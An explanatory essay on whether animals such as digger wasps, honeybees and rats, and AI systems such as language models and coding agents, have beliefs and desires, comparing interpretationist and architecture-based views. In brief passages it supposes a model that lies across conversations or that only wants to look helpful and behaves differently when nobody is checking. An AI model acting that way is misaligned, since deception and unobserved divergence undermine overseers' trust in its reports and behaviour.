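# Which animals and AI systems count as having beliefs and desires

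## What beliefs, desires and modules are

Beliefs and desires are the states of mind people most often cite to explain what someone did. A belief represents how things are, and it can guide many different actions, depending on what its holder wants. A desire sets a goal and moves its holder to act in ways it believes will achieve that goal. Most philosophers accept that adult humans have both, but there is far less agreement about rats, bees and octopuses. The same dispute has opened over artificial intelligence (AI) since programs began to write fluent text. Much of the dispute is about whether information and goals come together in one process when the animal or machine acts, or sit in separate systems that each drive their own behaviour.

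### Why neither explains an action alone

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, and it is true if it does and false if it doesn't. The world is supposed to match a desire, which is satisfied if the world does and unsatisfied if it doesn't. If there is no juice in the fridge, believing that there is some is a mistake, but wanting some is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands in this respect.

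The same article has a man called Mr Xi heading for the fridge. Asked why, he answers that he is thirsty and that there is a drink in there. Take away the belief and his thirst gives him no reason to go to the fridge rather than the tap. Take away the thirst and he stays on the couch, like everyone else in the house who knows what the fridge contains. The belief is also good for more than drinking: if he were writing a shopping list, or hiding the last bottle from a guest, it would lead him to do something quite different. (Even the pair may not get him up, if he wants to stay put more than he wants the drink.)

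Beliefs and desires must also combine according to what they are about. In *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), the philosopher Carruthers gives the example of someone who decides not to water some new plants because they believe it will rain here today. Believing that it will rain somewhere else today, or here next week, would lead to a different decision, so the reasoning has to be sensitive to the parts of the belief, such as the place and the time.

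Dispositional accounts of desire usually say that a creature desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it *believes* are likely to bring it about (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Desire*, 2009). Someone who wants a mango, for example, will try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she believes she can get one. The definition includes belief because being disposed to bring something about isn't enough for desiring it. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't desire to. On this definition, a creature with no beliefs has no desires, however persistently it does the same thing.

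### Modules and integration

A module is a specialised subsystem that does one kind of job with limited access to information elsewhere in the same animal or network. The term comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who listed nine typical features of modules in 1983, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. The feature he cared about most was encapsulation, which means that a module can draw only on its input and its own private store of information while it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, because your visual system doesn't use your knowledge that they are equal.

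Fodor thought that perception and language were modular and that reasoning and decision were not. Carruthers and others hold that reasoning and decision are modular too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* compares a mind of this kind to a Swiss army knife. Descartes, by contrast, took reason to be an all-purpose instrument.

Integration is the degree to which an animal or machine combines information and goals from different subsystems when it chooses an action. An animal with separate modules for navigating and for tracking its food stores could still be well integrated if both feed into a common decision process. The case for belief is weaker if each module runs separately all the way from the senses to the muscles. The animal's homing system could then register where water is without the animal being able to use that information when thirsty.

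### Two wasps and what people say about them

The standard example of behaviour that only looks thoughtful comes from a digger wasp, *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, this happened forty times in a row. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent.

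The record is much less consistent. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre and followed the cricket test through a century of later work.

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, one colony | Kept repeating; forty times in one wasp |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, another colony | Dragged the cricket straight in, some sooner than others |
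| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Broke off after four to seven rounds, on three separate days |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty rounds, then broke off |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four rounds at most |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated all fifteen trials, 10 broke off, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

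Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book from 1931, gives the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left it out, and the philosophers who quoted him did not look further. The repetition may also be useful to the wasp. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought that re-entering helps keep prey from getting stuck in the tunnel.

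This correction can also be overstated. Twelve of the 31 wasps repeated the same motions fifteen times, which is a lot of repetition. A wasp that stops after seven rounds need not have worked anything out, since a routine that weakens with use would also stop. Still, Keijzer's history rules out citing *Sphex* as an established case of a creature that can never break from its routine.

Carruthers, in *On being Simple Minded* (2004), describes similar behaviour in an Australian digger wasp, which builds a mud tower ending in a downturned bell over her burrow to keep out parasites. If someone buries the tower while she is building it, she builds higher. If they bury it once she has started on the bell, she carries on, and the bell ends up against the ground, where it is useless. If they drill a small hole in the neck, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole, apparently unable to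 make a minor repair.

This account seems to be based on the experiments in Smith (1978), *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*, where the wasps repaired their nests more flexibly than the account suggests. When Smith broke nearly finished funnels back to earlier stages, all twelve wasps rebuilt them, one of them seven times. Four wasps mended gaps in the bell, and another four mended holes in the neck. The four that built second funnels had holes too far from the rim for them to reach without slipping off the smooth mud. They inspected the damage at length, and one waited twenty hours before starting again. A fifth wasp, whose bell was narrow enough for her to brace her legs against, filled the hole.

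The burying result holds up, though, and Smith explains all of the building without attributing a plan to the wasp. Some measurable feature of the funnel triggers each stage. For example, the wasp bends the stem over until its opening is about 20 degrees from horizontal, and that angle triggers her to start the bell. When Smith tilted three funnels back, the wasps extended the curve until the angle was right again. The same kind of rule explains the double funnel, because a hole in the neck resembles the hole in the ground where a wasp normally starts a stem. So a wasp can correct many errors without representing the finished funnel, and repair alone is weak evidence of belief.

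Carruthers holds that if an animal's behaviour consisted entirely of routines like these, there would be no reason to credit it with beliefs or desires. A bodily state such as pregnancy triggers the routine, perception guides each step, and a simple rule ends it, so the animal never needs to represent what the routine is for. In his view, the ability to switch between routines makes no difference. Some male crickets sing for mates while others wait silently near a singer to intercept the females, and a silent male may start singing if the singers disappear. Some process in the cricket must take account of its circumstances, but that process may only be selecting which fixed programme to run.

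A rigid routine doesn't show that an animal has no beliefs, just as sneezing doesn't show that people have none. In research that the University of Cambridge described in 2025, for example, Jeremy Field and colleagues found that wild female digger wasps remember the locations of up to nine nests, feed their young in order of age, and put off feeding those that got more food earlier. They make more mistakes when they have more offspring, according to the University of Exeter. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to wild females of the digger wasp *Ammophila pubescens* at different points in their nesting cycle. They found both fixed and flexible responses, and whether a female took the prey depended strongly on what she had learned by inspecting her brood. Whether she has a belief about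 her brood depends on what else she can do with that information.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They store what the network has learned and normally stay fixed once it is in use. Its *activations* are the temporary values it computes while processing an input. A *circuit* is a group of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation.

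A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

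A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It converts each token into a long list of numbers, then updates that list layer by layer, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. A sampling program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and feeds the lengthened text back in. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Further training, often using people's ratings of its answers, turns it into an assistant. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the first stage rewards plausible continuations and does not directly reward representing the truth. The model might still come to represent the world, because doing so could improve its predictions.

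Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to search the web or edit a file, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An *instance* is the model together with the text of one such task or conversation. Millions of instances can run on the same weights but contain quite different information, so the answer to "what does the model believe?" may differ between the weights and an instance.

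### What hangs on the answer

Whether a system has beliefs and desires matters most immediately for explaining its behavior. If it really has them, knowing them lets you predict what it will do in a new situation, even if it acts in a way it never has before. If it has only routines, describing it in terms of beliefs and desires will work until the situation changes, and then it will mislead you.

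Talk of AI deception depends on the same point. To lie is, roughly, to say what you believe to be false because you want someone to accept it. A false statement from a system without such states is a different kind of fault, and probably has a different remedy. Worries that powerful AI systems will pursue goals at odds with ours likewise assume, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, that the systems have goals. (A system without them could still do a great deal of damage.)

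Desires also bear on moral standing, because on some theories of well-being you are harmed when your desires are frustrated. Carruthers argues that frustrated desire is what matters even in pain. People on certain forms of morphine report that their pain feels the same but that they no longer care about it, and he thinks we then needn't feel sorry for them. For him, the basic question about an animal is therefore whether it has desires that can be frustrated. He believes that many insects and spiders do, so anyone who cares about mammals but not about individual bees would need a principled reason for treating them differently. The morphine case seems less decisive than he suggests. One could reply that the drug removes a feeling, the awfulness of the pain, and that this feeling was what mattered.

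That reply brings in the separate question of consciousness, or whether there is anything it is like to be the creature. A person can want for months to propose marriage without constantly thinking about it, and Freud's followers posit desires that people may never notice in themselves without help. If attitudes like these can guide behaviour while unconscious, then evidence about what guides a bee or a language model doesn't by itself show what it feels, if anything. Some philosophers don't separate the two questions. John Searle holds that beliefs must be at least potentially conscious, and Galen Strawson ties desire to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure, so that a creature incapable of feeling would want nothing, whatever it did. The action-based definition of desire given earlier, by contrast, lets us investigate how an animal or machine uses information and goals without first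 settling what it feels.

There are four competing views of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists, of whom Dennett is the best known, hold that a system has them if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Carruthers defends the architecture view, which requires beliefs and desires to be distinct, structured inner states that interact to cause behaviour, and he applies it to honeybees. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson requires that an agent know what its actions bring about. Rats seem to meet this requirement, since they stop working for a food after it has come to disgust them. Donald Davidson and John McDowell require language, or the ability to appreciate reasons as reasons, which would probably exclude every animal except humans.

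## The view that predictable, rational behaviour is enough

Of the four views, interpretationism makes it easiest for animals and machines to count as having beliefs and desires, because the test is how they behave. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett compares two ways of understanding the question of whether someone has a particular belief. The first is that it is like asking whether she has a particular virus, which depends on a fact inside her that an outsider can often guess reliably. The second is that it is like asking whether she has talent. If a pianist plays superbly for decades, including music she has never seen before, nobody thinks a brain scan could reveal that she had no talent. Dennett's own view is between the two. He thinks beliefs are perfectly objective, but that the only way to find out whether something has them is to treat it as a rational agent and see how well that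 predicts its behaviour.

### Predicting by assuming rationality

Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. You assume that the thing you want to predict is rational. You work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, you can predict, without knowing anything about bird brains, that a blackbird will fly off when it has a cat in full view, because it needs to stay alive.

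Dennett first set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which applies it to a chess computer. You could in principle predict the computer's next move by tracing the currents through its circuits (the physical stance) or by working through its program (the design stance). In practice, its opponent looks for the computer's best move and expects it to make that move. This works even if the opponent has never seen the program. It stops working if the program has a bug, and then someone has to read the code.

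To test whether this method is only useful to people who don't know enough physics, Dennett imagines Martians who know all of it and can calculate every movement on Earth. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to pick up some wine on the way home, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. The Martians get the same answer after an enormous calculation, and the Earthling's success looks miraculous to them. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that the Martians have missed a real pattern, one that holds despite a great deal of physical variation. For example, if the usual road is closed, the husband takes another one and still brings the wine.

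### Belief and desire as a package

Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other in 1984, in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote. You desire something when you are inclined to do whatever would probably achieve it if your beliefs were true. You believe something when you are inclined to do whatever would probably satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true.

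Each definition mentions the other state, which looks circular, but an interpreter can assign both states at once and check the pair against later behaviour. Suppose a fox is digging in the snow. If we assume she is hungry, the digging suggests that she believes there is a vole underneath, and if we assume she has that belief, it suggests that she is hungry. The digging establishes neither by itself, so the interpreter assigns both and then checks, for example, whether she gives up if the vole bolts and whether she ignores voles after a large meal.

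On this view, storing information isn't enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a language model could represent the world in its activations, as the Othello network represents the board, and still have no beliefs if its behaviour were too disorganised to count as pursuing anything.

### One test for animals and machines

Interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in the right way, however it is organised inside. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give two reasons. First, people attributed beliefs to one another, mostly correctly, long before they knew how the body worked. Second, aliens who behaved much as we do could presumably have beliefs even if their insides were nothing like ours. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) adds that we could know such aliens had beliefs while unsure whether anything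 in them could support consciousness.

The alien example shows that a believer doesn't need a human brain, but not that predictable, rational behaviour is enough for belief. The aliens might still have separate, structured states for belief and desire, built out of something else, so a defender of the architecture view could agree that they have beliefs.

If interpretationists are right, the same standard applies to an octopus and a language model, and neither needs to resemble us internally or be very intelligent to meet it. Lederman and Mahowald note that rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs according to many theories, though nobody thinks these animals are superintelligent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly accepts our everyday habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models as a starting point, open to correction, because these states can be understood in undemanding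 terms. It advises more caution about consciousness.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their formulation, as quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The test applies separately to each proposed set of beliefs and desires, so a system that passes for one set may fail for another.

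Lederman and Mahowald spell out "sufficiently well" in terms of accuracy, power (predictions across many circumstances that we can specify independently) and tractability (how easy the predictions are to work out). An apple's desire to reach the ground is a very tractable explanation of its fall, but it has no power, because we can't tell when the apple has the desire except by its falling. Someone's desire for coffee, by contrast, predicts that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when a friend will want coffee.

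In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers offers a way to use this test without accepting the theory. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and he defines *quasi-desire* in the same way. He is stipulating the meaning of a new term, not offering a theory of belief. He says that quasi-beliefs "are cheap" (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape, and quasi-desires to travel over it.

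Congdon objects that this standard is too easy to meet to be of interest, since ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' words into stock replies, would quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. That is true, but it doesn't count against Chalmers, who wants a word for discussing what a model will do while leaving open whether it has real beliefs. Cases like ELIZA are a problem for interpretationists, though, because they say that meeting this standard is what real belief amounts to.

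### Thermostats and routines

When a thermostat set to 65 degrees closes its switch, we could say that it perceived that the room was too cold, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. Describing the thermostat this way predicts its behaviour very well.

*AI Wellbeing* distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which predictable, rational behaviour is enough for having beliefs, from supplemented versions, which add further conditions. A pure interpretationist may have to accept that thermostats have beliefs. Dennett adds the condition that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A simple thermostat does not meet this condition, because its behaviour is easy to explain physically: a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and touches a contact. Anyone who knows this can predict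 everything they could predict by attributing beliefs to the thermostat, and also what happens when dust gets between the contacts.

Jonathan Bennett makes the condition more precise in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. One mechanism explains every case in which the thermostat "wants" the room warmer. An animal looking for food behaves in many different ways in response to different sensory inputs, and Bennett doubts that any single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. So describing it in terms of belief and desire captures something the mechanical description leaves out. This is a good reply, although it doesn't produce a sharp boundary. Dennett imagines giving a thermostat more and more ways to detect cold and do something about it, and he doesn't think it starts to believe things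 at any particular moment.

Beliefs and desires predict the behaviour of some digger wasps but not others. If a *Sphex* female wants her cricket in the burrow and believes, having just looked, that the burrow is clear, she should pull the cricket straight in the next time an experimenter moves it. But some wasps in Brockmann's study never stopped checking the burrow first, and a simple rule ("cricket at the entrance, so go in") predicts their behaviour much better. The mud wasps are a clearer case, because Smith's rules predict both their repairs and their useless bells, while a desire for a working funnel predicts only the repairs.

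To predict whether an *Ammophila pubescens* female provisioning her nest will accept a caterpillar, by contrast, an observer needs to know what she found when she last inspected her brood, as well as what is in front of her. That makes attributing beliefs to her more useful, though a narrow rule with a memory might predict her behaviour just as well. An interpretationist could consistently say that a wasp has a belief about her young but none about her funnel.

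### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a table that lists a sensible reply to every conversation up to some length, say an hour. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply listed next to it. It never works anything out, yet it converses like an intelligent person, so interpretationists seem committed to saying that it has beliefs. Block thought that all the intelligence it showed belonged to the people who filled in the table.

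Lederman and Mahowald argue that someone fooled by ELIZA for an hour would still be wrong to credit it with beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table is more accurate and more powerful, and predicts its mistakes. This argument doesn't extend to Block's machine, which doesn't make those mistakes. Predicting Block's machine from its table would also be impractical. If a user had only 1,000 things to say at each of 20 turns, the table would need 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ entries for the last turn alone, roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Predicting the machine from beliefs and desires would be far more tractable and just as accurate, so by Lederman and Mahowald's own criteria it should count as having them.

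An interpretationist can reply that no such machine could exist, and that we shouldn't put much trust in our intuitions about impossible machines. This is a reasonable point about evidence, since any real system that converses this well must produce its answers more efficiently. But it doesn't settle whether the machine would have beliefs if it did exist. It is hard to accept that it would, yet denying it means admitting that the way a system produces its behaviour matters, which gives up pure interpretationism.

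Testing real neural networks on new cases can at least rule out that they are using a plain table. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers trained a network without any of the games that start with one of those moves. The network did equally well on the missing games, which a table of past games would not have included. They also describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). At first it scored 100% on the sums it had seen and badly on new ones, as a table would. After about 10,000 rounds of training it had learned a general method, and then it lost the components it had used for memorising.

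### Rival interpretations of the same behaviour

Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit a system's behaviour equally well. Quine and Davidson raised this harder problem, and *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies it to AI. Suppose a rat always turns left at a fork, and chooses the side with the higher expected value, which is the chance of finding food there multiplied by what the food is worth to it. The rat may believe that food is more likely on the left and value the food on both sides equally, or it may believe that food is equally likely on both sides and prefer the food on the left.

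| Interpretation | Chance of food (left, right) | Worth of the food (left, right) | Expected value (left, right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It expects food on the left | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| It prefers the food on the left | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |

The two interpretations differ on what the rat believes and wants, but they predict the same turn. More generally, an agent's choices stay the same if you multiply the probability of some state of the world by any positive factor, divide the value of every outcome in that state by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

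A new situation can often distinguish between the two interpretations. If the rat can see identical food on both sides, the first interpretation predicts no preference and the second might predict that it still goes left. But an interpreter can always save a theory by adding another strange belief. Wilder notes in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so an interpreter needs some standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. Smolin and Wilder make the same point mathematically. Even a single number representing a degree of belief could encode any behaviour if we put no limits on how actions may depend on it. So when they test whether one underlying belief predicts a language model's answers and decisions, they allow only simple relationships, such as an action becoming steadily more likely as the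 belief gets stronger.

Dennett's procedure further limits which beliefs and desires we can attribute to an animal. A rat ought to want food and safety, and ought to believe roughly what its senses and past experience support. These limits are looser for a language model, which has no biological needs and whose apparent goals come from its training and from what the user has typed. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two explanations for why a model's behaviour varies so much between conversations. Each conversation may produce a new agent, such as one that wants to beat the user at chess and has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, may explain the behaviour in all of them. Contradictory statements in different conversations may be the sincere opinions of different agents if the first explanation is right, or lies if the second is.

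Some interpretationists accept that rival interpretations will sometimes fit equally well. Davidson, who also held that only creatures with language have beliefs, compared such rivals to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison is reassuring only if the rivals agree about everything the system would do. "It wants to help" and "it wants to look helpful" could both fit every observed conversation but predict different behaviour when nobody is checking. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies this problem to Chalmers's proposal of a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's beliefs and aims derived from its internal processes. If the facts don't determine a single interpretation, the log's contents will depend partly on its writer's choices.

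### How a chatbot does

The case for attributing beliefs instead of relying on a mechanical description is much stronger for chatbots than for thermostats. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a language model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. The model then says that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. Its weights and training data explain these answers completely, but nobody could use that explanation to predict the next one. We can predict it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes something up. If it states without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

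Lederman and Mahowald also describe asking GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for the person and tell the person's story. It told the story of "Marion Starlight", a French revolutionary who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The character is recognisably Robespierre. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to refer to someone with it. They take the example as some evidence that the model has intentions, since anyone who denies this needs another account of how the name came to refer to Robespierre. The evidence is fairly weak, because one could also deny that the name refers to anyone until a reader works out who is meant.

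Agents that write software come closer to Bennett's food-seeking animal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe these agents as dividing a task into smaller goals, writing and testing code, and trying something else when a plan fails. Someone who knows what the user asked for can predict much of this without knowing which commands the agent will issue. Goldstein and Levinstein still think it is an open question whether these agents have beliefs and desires. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the case that they do, because a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change an agent's behaviour.

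Congdon similarly objects that a model's quasi-beliefs seem to reverse as soon as a user tells it to play a villain. An actor's apparent beliefs change just as quickly, so this alone doesn't show that the model has no underlying beliefs. Chalmers thinks that current models have enough of a consistent core to support many quasi-beliefs, with gaps where their answers are inconsistent. Lederman and Mahowald take a similar view. If a model contradicted itself badly about Lu, they would stop crediting it with beliefs about Lu, but they would deny that it had any beliefs at all only if it did the same on every subject.

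## The view that beliefs and desires need the right inner architecture

In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers uses a case like the following to argue that when we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, we are talking about inner causes. The person who doesn't water her new plants because she believes it will rain might also want to finish her book. Either state would make sense of her staying in, but perhaps only the belief caused her to stay, and she would have put the book down if she had expected a dry day. An interpretationist can reply that the two explanations predict different behaviour in that case. They do, but the natural explanation of that difference is that her belief caused her to stay in and her desire to finish the book didn't.

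According to *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires place no substantive constraint on how we are organised inside. In *On being Simple Minded*, Carruthers assumes that they do constrain it, on the grounds that we can describe even the most rigid routine as if it came from beliefs and desires. He then asks how simple a creature could be and still have the right organisation.

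### Three designs

Carruthers draws three diagrams of how perception might lead to action. In the simplest, perception and bodily states act directly on a stock of "action schemata", ready-made programmes for movements such as landing or flying in a given direction. Carruthers explains the digger wasps' routines this way. He wouldn't credit a creature with a mind if it had only this architecture, even if it could add to the stock by learning new habits.

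Another design puts beliefs and desires in between. Perception updates the beliefs, bodily states such as hunger affect the desires, and a process of practical reasoning combines the two to select an action schema. ("Practical reasoning" is a grand name for what may be no more than looking up where the wanted thing is and setting a course.)

The last design has both routes, so a bodily state can trigger a movement directly or influence a decision. Humans have this design, since we can both cough and plan, and Carruthers thinks honeybees do too. The two routes may use different perceptions. He cites a theory that the visual information guiding our movements from moment to moment isn't available for forming beliefs. If so, a fish could see a net well enough to dodge it without having any belief about it.

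### What the inner states must be like

Carruthers requires belief and desire states to be distinct, discrete, structured, and causally effective through their structure.

Beliefs and desires are distinct if one kind of state guides action and another motivates it. A single urge to fly north whenever hungry would both guide and motivate action, so it would be neither a belief nor a desire. They are discrete if the animal can gain or lose one without the rest changing, as when a bee learns that one patch of flowers is depleted. They are structured if each has parts that correspond to what it is about, such as a substance, a distance and a direction.

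The last condition is that these parts affect what the animal does. If a bee's brain stored each fact under an arbitrary code number, with 417 for "nectar is 200 metres north of the hive" and 418 for "nectar is 200 metres east of the hive", the codes would carry the information, but no part of 417 would stand for north. No general process could then set the bee's course by reading that part, so the bee would need a separate instruction for every code.

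Dennett thinks that only language provides the discrete, structured states that Carruthers requires for belief, and that these states arrived with inner speech. He can therefore credit a bee with beliefs, because doing so predicts its behaviour, while denying that it has such states.

### The case for honeybees

Honeybees get information from several learning systems. They learn where the sun is at each time of day, starting from an inborn expectation that it will be in the east in the morning and the west in the afternoon. They track their own position by path integration, adding up the direction and length of each leg of a flight, and they judge length by how the scene moves past their eyes. They also learn which way home lies from particular landmarks, and they learn about distant sites by following other bees' dances. A returning forager dances a figure of eight on a vertical surface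 inside the hive. The angle of its central run from the vertical gives the direction of the site relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance.

Their goals also depend on many things. A forager is less likely to dance if the nectar is dilute, if an equally good site is closer, or if a storm is coming and recruits might not get back. Bees scouting for a new nest take account of a cavity's volume, damp and draughts, the size and direction of its entrance, and its height above the ground. Sometimes they stop dancing to inspect a site that another scout is advertising.

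Carruthers concludes that any of a bee's goals can in principle draw on any of its information, which lets it do things it has never done before. He suggests that such a mind might have only a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief. Thirty desires and 3,000 beliefs would give 90,000 possible pairings, although most would be useless. For example, knowing where the tree sap is doesn't help a bee that wants water. The behaviour he describes covers only a tiny fraction of the pairings, so his conclusion extrapolates far beyond it.

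### One fact, two directions

His main illustration is a pair of inferences that use the same stored fact.

| | Trip out | Trip home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief about the nectar | It is 200 metres north of the hive | It is 200 metres north of the hive |
| Belief about where the bee is | At the hive | At the nectar |
| Desire | Nectar | Hive |
| Action | Fly 200 metres north | Fly 200 metres south |

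The rule is roughly that if the thing you want is a certain distance away in a certain direction, you go that far in that direction. The bee needs an extra step on the trip home, because the stored fact gives only the way from the hive to the nectar. Carruthers suggests that the bee swaps the two places and adds 180 degrees to the direction, so north becomes south and 30 degrees west of the sun becomes 210 degrees.

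A weakness of the example is that the bee's location and its desire change together. A bee with no desires, just a rule to fly north from the hive and south from the flowers, would make the same two trips. A better example would be a bee halfway along the route. If it flew 100 metres north when it wanted nectar and 100 metres south when it wanted to go home, only the desire could explain the difference.

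It also isn't clear that an ordinary flight home uses the stored fact. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes a simulated insect whose path integrator keeps a running total of its distance and direction from home. On the way out, the integrator subtracts this total from the stored location of the food, which is 200 metres north of the nest. The total is zero at the nest, so the insect has to go 200 metres north. On the way back, the goal is home, whose location is zero, and subtracting the running total of 200 metres north gives 200 metres south. The insect needs only its running total to get home, so it would get there even if it had forgotten where the food was.

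To show that one stored fact serves both trips, we need an animal that finds its way home from memory. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that walking bumblebees do so. The bees kept several directions and distances in long-term memory at once, and could recall them at a familiar place to head home.

A sceptic could object that the fact a bee stores isn't about nectar. The dance doesn't signal what the dancer has found, and other bees learn that by sampling her load. Tasting nectar might just switch a bee into a routine of flying wherever the dance points. Carruthers replies that bees don't dance for even rich nectar if it is too far away, and that other bees ignore dances for such sites, so a bee must combine distance and value before deciding. But this doesn't show enough, because a bee could weigh sweetness against distance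 and respond to the total without representing nectar as being in a particular place.

He has a better example from the biologist Thomas Seeley. When a feeding site runs out late in the day, a few of the bees that foraged there check it from time to time the next morning. The rest wait in the hive and aren't recruited to other sites. They start foraging again only when they encounter a dance that indicates nectar at their old site. Each waiting bee has to remember a location without flying to it, and then match it to new information about the same place.

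### Would separate modules be too wasteful?

Carruthers supports his account of the bee by arguing that the alternative, a separate module for each kind of behaviour running from the senses to the muscles, would be wasteful. He counts at least five such behaviours: scouting, returning to the hive, deciding whether to dance and then dancing, returning to a food source, and following a dance to a new site. Each module would have to work out directions and distances for itself. He calls this "wildly implausible", and adds in the later paper that extra brain mass uses a lot of energy.

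The saving may be small, though. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, simulated path integration with a circuit based on a region of the insect brain. The layers that take in compass information and keep the running total contain 56 model neurons. Four more copies would add 224, and a honeybee's brain has about a million neurons. The real circuit is probably larger, and the eyes and landmark memories need far more tissue, but energy use alone seems unlikely to rule out repeating this calculation. Repetition can also help an animal cope when one system fails.

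The argument is stronger when applied to what the bee learns. A scout that finds nectar may dance about it minutes later and fly back to it the next day. If the modules for scouting, dancing and returning were sealed off from one another, each would need its own record of every flight, including flights that another module controlled. Any new behaviour would need another record. This is possible, but a shared record seems much more likely.

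The parts of a system can share information without combining it with goals in one decision. Carruthers takes his rival design from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots didn't have sealed modules. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a "subsumption architecture" built in layers. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Each new layer works with those below it to produce a complete behaviour, and it can take control by replacing the signals inside a lower layer. No layer has a central controller, and there is no memory that all the parts share. But a higher layer can read data from a lower one, so it doesn't have to repeat the lower layer's work.

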